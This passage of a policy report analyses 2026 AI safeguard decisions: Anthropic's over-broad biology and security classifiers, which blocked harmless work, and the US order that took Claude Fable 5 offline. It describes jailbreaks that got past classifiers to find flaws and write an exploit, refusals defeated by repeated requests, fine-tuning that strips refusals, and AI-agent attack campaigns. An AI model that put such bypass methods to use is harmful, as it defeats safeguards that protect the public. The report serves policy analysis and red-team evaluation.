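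| 9 November, with Fable 5.2 | Access programme for scientists expanded | Access programme for defenders expanded |

The August change did little for professional biologists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, noted that virology, toxicology and molecular design were still off limits. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional research or drug development. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% figure more narrowly, as the fall in blocks on harmless elementary and medical questions. Opus could probably answer those questions nearly as well, so the revision removed most of the false positives but a much smaller share of the harm they did.

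The September figures for cybersecurity also need care. People using Anthropic's programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of this reduction came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for flaws, which it had until then treated as too ambiguous. The previous safeguards also included the classifier added after the June order, so some of the reduction may only have undone the effect of that classifier. Fable 5.1 still passed requests to an Opus model if they involved writing attacks, testing a client's defences by attacking them, or searching for flaws in programs without their source code.

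For biologists, Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. It gives vetted scientists a version of Mythos whose biology safeguards allow professional research, while the other safeguards stay in place. At launch in June, Anthropic said some researchers would get such access "in the coming weeks". By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants, and access to Mythos 5.1 was still limited to American organisations. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations to apply to the expanded programme.

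Scientific credentials alone would be a poor test of who should get access. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Such research can have an innocent purpose, so the cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. But they suggest that someone has to examine the project as well as the applicant's qualifications.

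### Whether to begin with a broad block

Anthropic defends the original block by saying it would otherwise have held back the whole model for "weeks or months" while it improved the safeguards. If so, the block was clearly better than waiting. Biologists could keep using Opus in either case, while programmers, lawyers and others got Fable 5 sooner. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it could also loosen the restriction at any time and use the blocked requests to find the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic said on the first day that the safeguards were too strict and it intended to narrow them.

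But launching before the August classifier was ready gave everyone else only about 40 more days of use, which is less than Anthropic might have expected. Fable 5 came out 59 days earlier than it would have otherwise, and the June order took it offline for 19 of those days. Anthropic could probably also have foreseen questions about blood tests. It rewrote and retrained the classifier within several weeks once it made this a priority, and could perhaps have done some of that work before the launch. For everyday health questions, then, it was reasonable to start with a broad block and narrow it later, but Anthropic made an avoidable mistake at the start.

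The block on professional biology is different because Anthropic has kept it on purpose. The justification is that Fable 5 could give a malicious user help unavailable elsewhere, which has to be rechecked as other models improve. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later exercise in which graders estimated how long the teams' work would have taken without the model. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If Opus models already provide more than half of the time saved, blocking the stronger model withholds less help from both researchers and attackers. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would cross it. Without a clear threshold, researchers also can't easily know what evidence would get the block lifted.

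Loosening a classifier too fast is also dangerous. Users complain about false positives, but nobody complains when a classifier misses a malicious request, so a company hears much more about false positives than about misses. Anthropic said that the August classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not give a miss rate. In the illustrative example, blocking 85% fewer harmless requests saves users $425,000, and each percentage-point drop in the catch rate adds $100,000 of expected harm. The looser classifier would therefore be an improvement if it caught 86% of malicious requests instead of 90%, but not if it caught 85%.

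## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government decided its safeguards weren't good enough. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic not to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

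| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The department's letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sues to overturn the order |
| 26 June | The department lets about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
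| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, because the government could choose who used it.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The order relied partly on the idea of a "deemed export". American export rules treat revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer in Boston who shows controlled blueprints to a French colleague may need the same licence as one who posts them to Paris. Permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose, but other foreigners don't. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

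Turning the models off for everyone was the only safe way for Anthropic to obey the order, because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners in the US, such as a Canadian working in Chicago. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

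That may have suited the government. Christakis notes in *The Anthropic episode* that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users. They had no obvious legal power to order this. The law on economic emergencies requires the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and no agency can recall AI software the way it can recall a medicine. Export controls were available at once, because the department can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without public consultation. But those controls restrict access by foreigners, as they did for encryption in the 1990s.

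Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Christakis points out that the order covered a French or British engineer protecting a hospital but not an American cybercriminal. This would have mattered more if Anthropic had been able to check passports, because the criminal would have kept access.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's parameters. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The government might reply that foreign companies can train rival models on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule exempts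 finished programs even though people can reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the law might cover individual answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack, but that a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

### What the Amazon researchers found

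The dispute centered on Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past one of them and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the department's letter said officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the evidence.

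Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. If that is right, what Amazon found added almost no risk, because an attacker who learned the trick could already have done the same things with a model that was free to download.

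Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but there is some outside support for it. The security experts who protested against the order also said that other models could repeat the findings. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading for the same reason.

The tests show that the flaws Amazon's researchers found were easy to find, but not that the same trick would have failed on harder flaws. Anthropic says the trick got only slightly past the classifier, into the safety margin of requests that are probably harmless, and exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 special. Outsiders can't check this without the Amazon report.

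A more worrying result came before the launch. Mowshowitz recalls in *American Government Takes Down Claude* that the British government's AI Security Institute had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak of Fable 5 and reported progress towards a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Mowshowitz doubted that this prompted the order, but given that result, it was not absurd for an official to distrust the safeguards in June.

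### What defenders lost

Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories two days after the shutdown, and the number had grown to nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories argued that a model has to recognise insecure code in order to write secure code, so the behaviour Amazon reported was not an attack skill. They also thought Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. They said the order had weakened defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

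Two of the letter's claims are in tension. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do the same work, the order did little to hinder attackers, but it also did little harm to defenders, who could switch to those models. Fable 5 was also of little use to security teams in June, because its classifiers blocked most security work. The letter says that people in the field joked about the classifiers on launch day. Programmers and other ordinary users lost more, since many had no equally good model to switch to.

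The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious for defenders, because its users were the partners in Project Glasswing. American partners on the government's list waited two weeks for access. Other partners, both domestic and foreign, waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating their access on 30 June. Former government adviser Peter Swire told Stokel-Walker that the United States harms its own security if its allies' critical infrastructure lacks the best defensive tools. That seems right, since an attack on a bank or telephone network in one country can disrupt others. Nobody has published an estimate of how many repairs the shutdown delayed.

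### The alarm abroad

Allied governments were mainly alarmed that Washington could take the model offline at all. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. A German member of the European Parliament wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia. Emmanuel Macron told the G7 that the reaction was "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Grenada Chronicle.

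Christakis argues that the order was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, because Americans lost the models too. He also thinks that Europeans who respond by giving up American models would only weaken their own defences. But the fear of suddenly losing access doesn't depend on Washington's intent, since a European hospital that loses a tool overnight is no better off if American hospitals lose it too.

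The reactions show how politicians felt that week, but any claim about what they will do is still a prediction. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that unilateral control could encourage allies to depend less on American AI in the long run. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, that the order undermined the government's own programme for selling American AI abroad. The order can't have caused the EU's plan to expand its own computing industry, which some people cited in discussing the order, because the European Commission had already published the plan on 3 June.

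### Whether users moved to Chinese models

Critics also said that the order would drive users to Chinese developers. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, launched its open-weight model GLM-5.2 one day after the shutdown. The order gave Zhipu an opening but didn't cause the launch, since such a model takes far longer than a day to develop.

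The best available figures come from OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each company's share of the text that users sent in June. The table shows the shares of four companies.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
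| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |

The figures don't show that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after the launch week, though *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that it did. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that the order didn't apply to, lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks, so GLM-5.2 may have been drawing users from other cheap models. Total traffic was also growing, and Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was over 20% higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. The zeros are also misleading, because they seem to leave out Zhipu's previous model, whose daily figures add up to nearly 2% of traffic in early June.

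GLM-5.2 had other attractions, including a price about a tenth of Fable 5's. The move to Chinese models had also started long before the shutdown. Quartz (2026) reports that American companies on OpenRouter had sent them more than 30% of their traffic every week since 8 February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. The effect of a 19-day shutdown is hard to detect against a trend that strong.

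Later data shows the same slow growth. The payments company Ramp found that the share of its AI-buying customers paying for platforms that offer open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Two readings six months apart can't show whether the order sped this up. Large companies probably moved little in June anyway. The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic OpenAI* reports that they usually take several months to replace an AI system and that some avoid Chinese models over data security concerns. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, so few businesses had come to rely on it. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would do much more damage.

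### The case for acting at once

Supporters of the order say officials had to decide before they knew how serious the problem was. A respected company had told them that people could get past the safeguards on a model that Anthropic itself described as exceptionally good at hacking. David Sacks, whose account Mowshowitz quotes in full, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Dario Amodei refused. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

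Anthropic disputed this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had given the company only verbal evidence, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with a harmful result. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that another part of the department did the evaluation, and confirmed that there had been no review by other departments. The government hasn't published the evaluation.

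The stronger argument for the order is that the government could reverse it, as it did, while nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. Suppose, using invented figures, that each day without the models costs users $10 million, and that there is a 5% chance that the jailbreak would lead to attacks that do $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million, so a suspension that ends with a repair is worthwhile if it lasts less than five days. If early tests then lower the estimated chance to 0.5%, the expected harm falls to $5 million, and even one more day isn't worthwhile.

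Uncertainty can therefore justify a short shutdown more easily than a long one. It was reasonable to be unsure on the evening of 12 June. But comparing Fable 5's answers with those of GPT-5.5 doesn't take weeks, and Anthropic said it had already done so before publishing its statement that day. Government testers would have needed longer to check whether the jailbreak could produce anything worse. Unless they found something undisclosed, it is hard to see why they needed until the end of the month.

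### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended existing work, since the government had been testing Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years and had helped test Fable 5.

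The classifier produced extra false positives in routine coding, which were worth accepting only if Amazon's method was dangerous. If Anthropic was right that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, the classifier prevented almost no harm and made a useful tool worse. In September, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, which suggests the company didn't consider this kind of work very dangerous, although rival models had also improved by then.

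The dispute also produced a draft scale for judging jailbreaks. Without one, Sacks could call the Amazon finding serious and Anthropic could call it minor, and neither had a definition to point to. Anthropic is developing the scale with partners that include Amazon, and it uses four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Output that speeds up even an expert's work scores highest.
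- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same method works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the method. One that is already public scores highest.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 regardless of anything else.

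Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would rate level 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon finding would also rate level 0.

The first criterion measures marginal risk, so the scale doesn't detect risk creep. The scale is a good way to decide how urgently a company should fix a jailbreak, but it can't show whether the total danger from all such models has become too great.

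### Whether a set procedure would have worked as well

Several critics of the order accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic does too, and wants a law that sets out how. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, proposes copying the way that security researchers report flaws in software:

1. The government tells the company about the jailbreak in confidence.
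2. The company gets a fixed period to repair its safeguards and show that the repair works.
3. If that fails, officials impose limits, starting with ones that fall short of a shutdown.

Officials would also have to show that the capability wasn't already available from open-weight or foreign models. Maldonado would allow a faster response to a credible risk of catastrophe. The Atlantic Council would add published criteria, a written finding of broad and ongoing harm, and a right of appeal. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The order against Fable 5 lasted only 19 days, so the time limit wouldn't have affected it. The written finding might have, because officials would have had to state what they thought the jailbreak could do, and Anthropic could then have tested that claim.

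Most of the gains probably didn't require a shutdown. Anthropic could have trained the classifier while Fable 5 was running, and the executive order of 2 June had already begun to set up a voluntary scheme for earlier government testing. It took a dispute to reveal the lack of a severity scale, but a dispute over a deadline would have worked equally well.

The best counterargument is that companies move faster under pressure, as OpenAI did when Italy banned ChatGPT. Kessler told Congress that developers now know the government has tools to limit their models if they ignore the voluntary scheme. But a procedure that can end in a shutdown puts pressure on companies too, and companies that know the standard can meet it in advance. An unpredictable order may also make researchers hesitate to report jailbreaks, or lead them to tell only the developer. Amazon's researchers were testing a partner's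 model, and their report led to everyone losing access to it.

A fixed period for repairs leaves the model in use while someone might be exploiting the jailbreak. A developer could reduce that danger by temporarily blocking far more requests of the kind involved, as Anthropic had done with nearly all biology requests. Mowshowitz suggested something like this on the weekend of the shutdown, arguing that a model that handles 90% of requests instead of 95% is much better than none. Broader blocking would not help against a universal jailbreak, since a user who can get past every classifier can get past a stricter one too. A short shutdown would then be the better choice, and the law would have to allow it.

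## Whether to restrict models with downloadable weights

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline with one letter because users had no copies of it. The department couldn't have done this to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out the next day, because anyone could download its parameters (also called weights). The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, see what people ask it, close an abuser's account or repair a weak safeguard in the copies. Anthropic began with a very strict biology block and loosened it later. A developer that publishes weights with loose safeguards can't tighten them in copies people have already downloaded, which makes whether to publish weights the hardest release decision.

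Some recent open models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but that testers got around this by repeating the request a few times. GLM-5.2's safeguards seem even weaker. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that they allow the model to help develop exploits. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

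The same openness also has benefits. AISI points out that users can run these models privately, adapt them, and rely on them without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw them. A hospital can use one on patients' records without sending them to anyone. Some safety research, including AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

### OpenAI's postponed release of gpt-oss

In March 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would release its first major language model with downloadable weights since GPT-2. In June he delayed the release until later in the summer. On 11 July he delayed it again, without setting a new date, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests. He wrote that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

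Developers of open-weight models had usually tested whether a model refused dangerous requests. That says little about what happens after somebody retrains it, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still couldn't build such a model from scratch. Then they did what that attacker might do:

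1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, with no loss of general ability.
2. They trained it on biology questions and laboratory procedures, and taught it to search the web for answers.
3. They separately trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.
4. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba.

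In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It generally outscored the other open models, but only slightly. In tests with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above a DeepSeek model that could search the web. It did much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

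The hacking training barely helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Needing that many attempts might not matter to someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but it would probably give away an intruder on a live system.

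Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk, and OpenAI says this contributed to its decision to publish.

The comparison with other open models is more convincing than the one with o3. The researchers didn't retrain the other open models for misuse, so they probably overestimated how far gpt-oss exceeds what an attacker could already build. The comparison with o3 favours OpenAI more than it appears to. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. But a real attacker using o3 would have to find those jailbreaks and avoid OpenAI's monitoring. Someone who has downloaded gpt-oss has to do neither, so gpt-oss would be more dangerous than o3 even if their scores were equal.

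A worst-case estimate can also become outdated. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and small training sets, and didn't restore the dangerous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. Anyone who still has gpt-oss can use any better methods invented since.

The July postponement lasted 25 days and produced some evidence, which makes it more worthwhile than most of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2. This time OpenAI also had a written threshold for danger. It rates a model "High" in biology if the model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and it had judged o3 to be below that threshold. But in July it had treated ChatGPT Agent as High, so its models were already close to the threshold. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could eventually reach it through risk creep.

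### What US policy has said

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict the weights of models then available. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials collect evidence of the risks, compare it with set thresholds, and be ready to restrict later models if necessary.

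The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open-weight models. *America's AI Action Plan*, published two weeks before gpt-oss came out, called for the government to encourage them, partly so that the rest of the world would build on American ones. By 2026 the worry in Washington was mostly about Chinese models. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is close to the monitoring the NTIA had recommended.

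Monitoring can show that a published model is doing harm, but too late to stop that model. The evidence can only inform the decision about the next one. Monitoring therefore works best if open models improve in small steps and lag far enough behind closed ones that people can see the dangers in closed models first.

### How far open models lag behind

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag for hacking at six to seven months.

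| What the test measured | Who measured it | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best at each time | 4 months on average |
| General ability | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, short tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
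| Hacking, long simulated attacks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

The measured lag of open models depends a lot on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can prepare for a test whose questions they have seen. Raschka's three-month figure also leaves out closed models that only vetted users can get, so the best-equipped defenders may have a longer lead.

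AISI had found that open models lagged six to ten months behind in hacking for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But it warned that its results don't predict how quickly open models will match the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, a roughly eightfold rise in the daily rate (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has said how many.

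The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" here means AI; a presidential order requires this usage.) It says the campaigns have been under way since at least October and have hit several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It doesn't say how many attacks there were or name the AI models. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks.

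Many of the attackers used ARTEX, a free program from China released in July 2026. It directs a team of AI agents through a break-in, from the first scan to the theft of data. Security staff can also use it to test their own defences. It works with whichever language model the user connects to it.

No agency has published the share of attacks that used open models. The NCSC blames the spread of programs like ARTEX "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without permission, but it doesn't say which matters more. Investigators have named models in two of the campaigns:

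- **South Korean banks:** Seven financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, along with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).
- **VAPOR PANDA:** This is the security company CrowdStrike's name for a spying group linked to China. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, says that one operator went after more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names the models as "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM".

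Both attackers therefore relied on a developer that publishes its weights. But two cases are far too few to estimate what share of attackers do this, and they may not be typical. CrowdStrike identified the tools in the Korean case from files on the attacker's own servers, which a more careful attacker would have protected.

It's also unclear whether these attackers needed the weights. Closing accounts no longer works once attackers run a model themselves, as the security engineer Julien Vehent argues in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026). But DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet, and The Korea Times doesn't report whether the attacker used that service or downloaded a model. CrowdStrike's word "commercial" suggests a paid service. If so, DeepSeek could have closed the accounts, but the attackers could then have downloaded a model and carried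 on.

A ban on publishing weights would do nothing to stop people from reselling access to hosted models, and might even bring the resellers more customers. To stop resale, the companies that host models would have to check more carefully who is using them.

Low prices probably attracted attackers too. Trent reports that VAPOR PANDA's agents read about 1.4 billion tokens just for planning in one break-in. At the price AISI gives for a simulated attack with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, that many tokens would cost about $17, compared with about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.5.

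### Saxe's case for publishing more

The fullest argument against restricting open models in 2026 came from Joshua Saxe, who wrote on 1 July, before the autumn attacks. Besides wide access to monitored closed models, Saxe wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight ones. The argument has five premises:

1. Attackers already have capable open models, which they can retrain for hacking, and they avoid closed ones.
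2. Defenders stand to gain more from AI than attackers do. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation, so they have less room to improve.
3. AI has been available to attackers for years without causing a crisis.
4. If American companies stop publishing, democracies will come to depend on models under the indirect control of the Chinese government, which is a greater danger than better-equipped hackers.
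5. Stopping the spread would require a level of cooperation between the United States and China that they haven't managed on other issues.

The autumn's events support most of what Saxe said about attackers' tools. The models in the Korean case were good enough, cheap and easy to get. Saxe was less accurate in saying that attackers avoid closed models, since the NCSC names illegal resellers alongside open models. Some attackers seem willing to use a hosted model if the account is in someone else's name.

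Vehent calls the models in the Korean attacks "mid-tier", so a rule against publishing the most capable models would not have covered them. A rule broad enough to include them would have to cover models that many people use for ordinary work.

The evidence on whether defenders gain more than attackers is mixed. Large software makers have clearly gained. The head of the NCSC said that the maintainers of Linux alone had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But the Korean attackers didn't need flaws in Linux, because they found online services that would give a customer's records to anyone who changed the identifying number in the request. Vehent says engineers have been reporting this kind of mistake for 20 years. A bank has to find and fix such a mistake itself. In September Dave Chismon,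 a senior NCSC official, said that attacks would probably grow because defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers could (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He seems to have been right about the near term.

Saxe's statement that "the sky is not falling" has held up worst. It was fair in July, and as late as 3 November the NCSC said experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise to match the record number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later it reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The lack of attacks so far was not strong evidence that they wouldn't come, especially when the tool many attackers ended up using was about to be published.

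Still, this falls short of the catastrophe some people feared. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Saxe had recommended much the same measures in July, such as closing exposed administration pages, adding a second login step and limiting what each account can do. Many organisations hadn't followed that advice, and the events of the autumn give them a stronger reason to do so.

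### Dependence on Chinese models

Saxe's worry about China has support in Congress. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen found that startups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

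Saxe's comparison of the situation to a world in which China controlled Windows is too strong. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own computers sends no data to China, and nobody in Beijing can switch the model off or change it with an update. In that respect the company is safer than a European one that relied on Fable 5 in June. The remaining danger is that the developer trained in a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code in certain situations, which is hard to rule out by testing. As Saxe says, this matters most when a model can run commands on important servers. But Saxe offers no estimate to support the claim that this danger "dramatically outweighs" the help that American open models would give to attackers.

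The chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The first recommendation restricts certain users rather than publishers, so it wouldn't hinder a hacker, but it could hinder some defenders. In an emergency like Hugging Face's, a power company under a strict version of the ban couldn't switch to GLM-5.2 and would need an American open model that was good enough. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models and three months behind the best Chinese open model.

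### What a national ban would change

If the United States had banned the publication of weights in December 2026, it would have blocked the open release of models like Ergo, while attackers kept using Kimi. Judging by the models' general ability, attackers would have been no worse off. But the ban would have taken away the best open alternative for defenders and researchers who can't use Chinese models.

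A ban would matter much more if an American company wanted to publish its strongest model. Publishing it would give attackers its abilities about three months sooner by the general measure, and six or seven months sooner by Epoch AI's measure of hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep such models closed, so for now a ban would mainly guard against them changing their minds. It would do little harm if it applied only to models well ahead of any that people could already download.

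The Chinese developers have more influence over the timing, because their releases determine how capable the best downloadable models are. Each release shortens the head start that Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted defenders. If the six-to-seven-month lag held for Claude Mythos Preview, an open model of similar strength would have arrived in October or November 2026, when open-source maintainers still had thousands of reported flaws to deal with.

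Attackers can exploit a software flaw even after developers have fixed it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had already published the fixes in its code but hadn't yet sent them to users.

Developers can't fix a mistake by taking a tool down. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, but the removal didn't stop the program from spreading.

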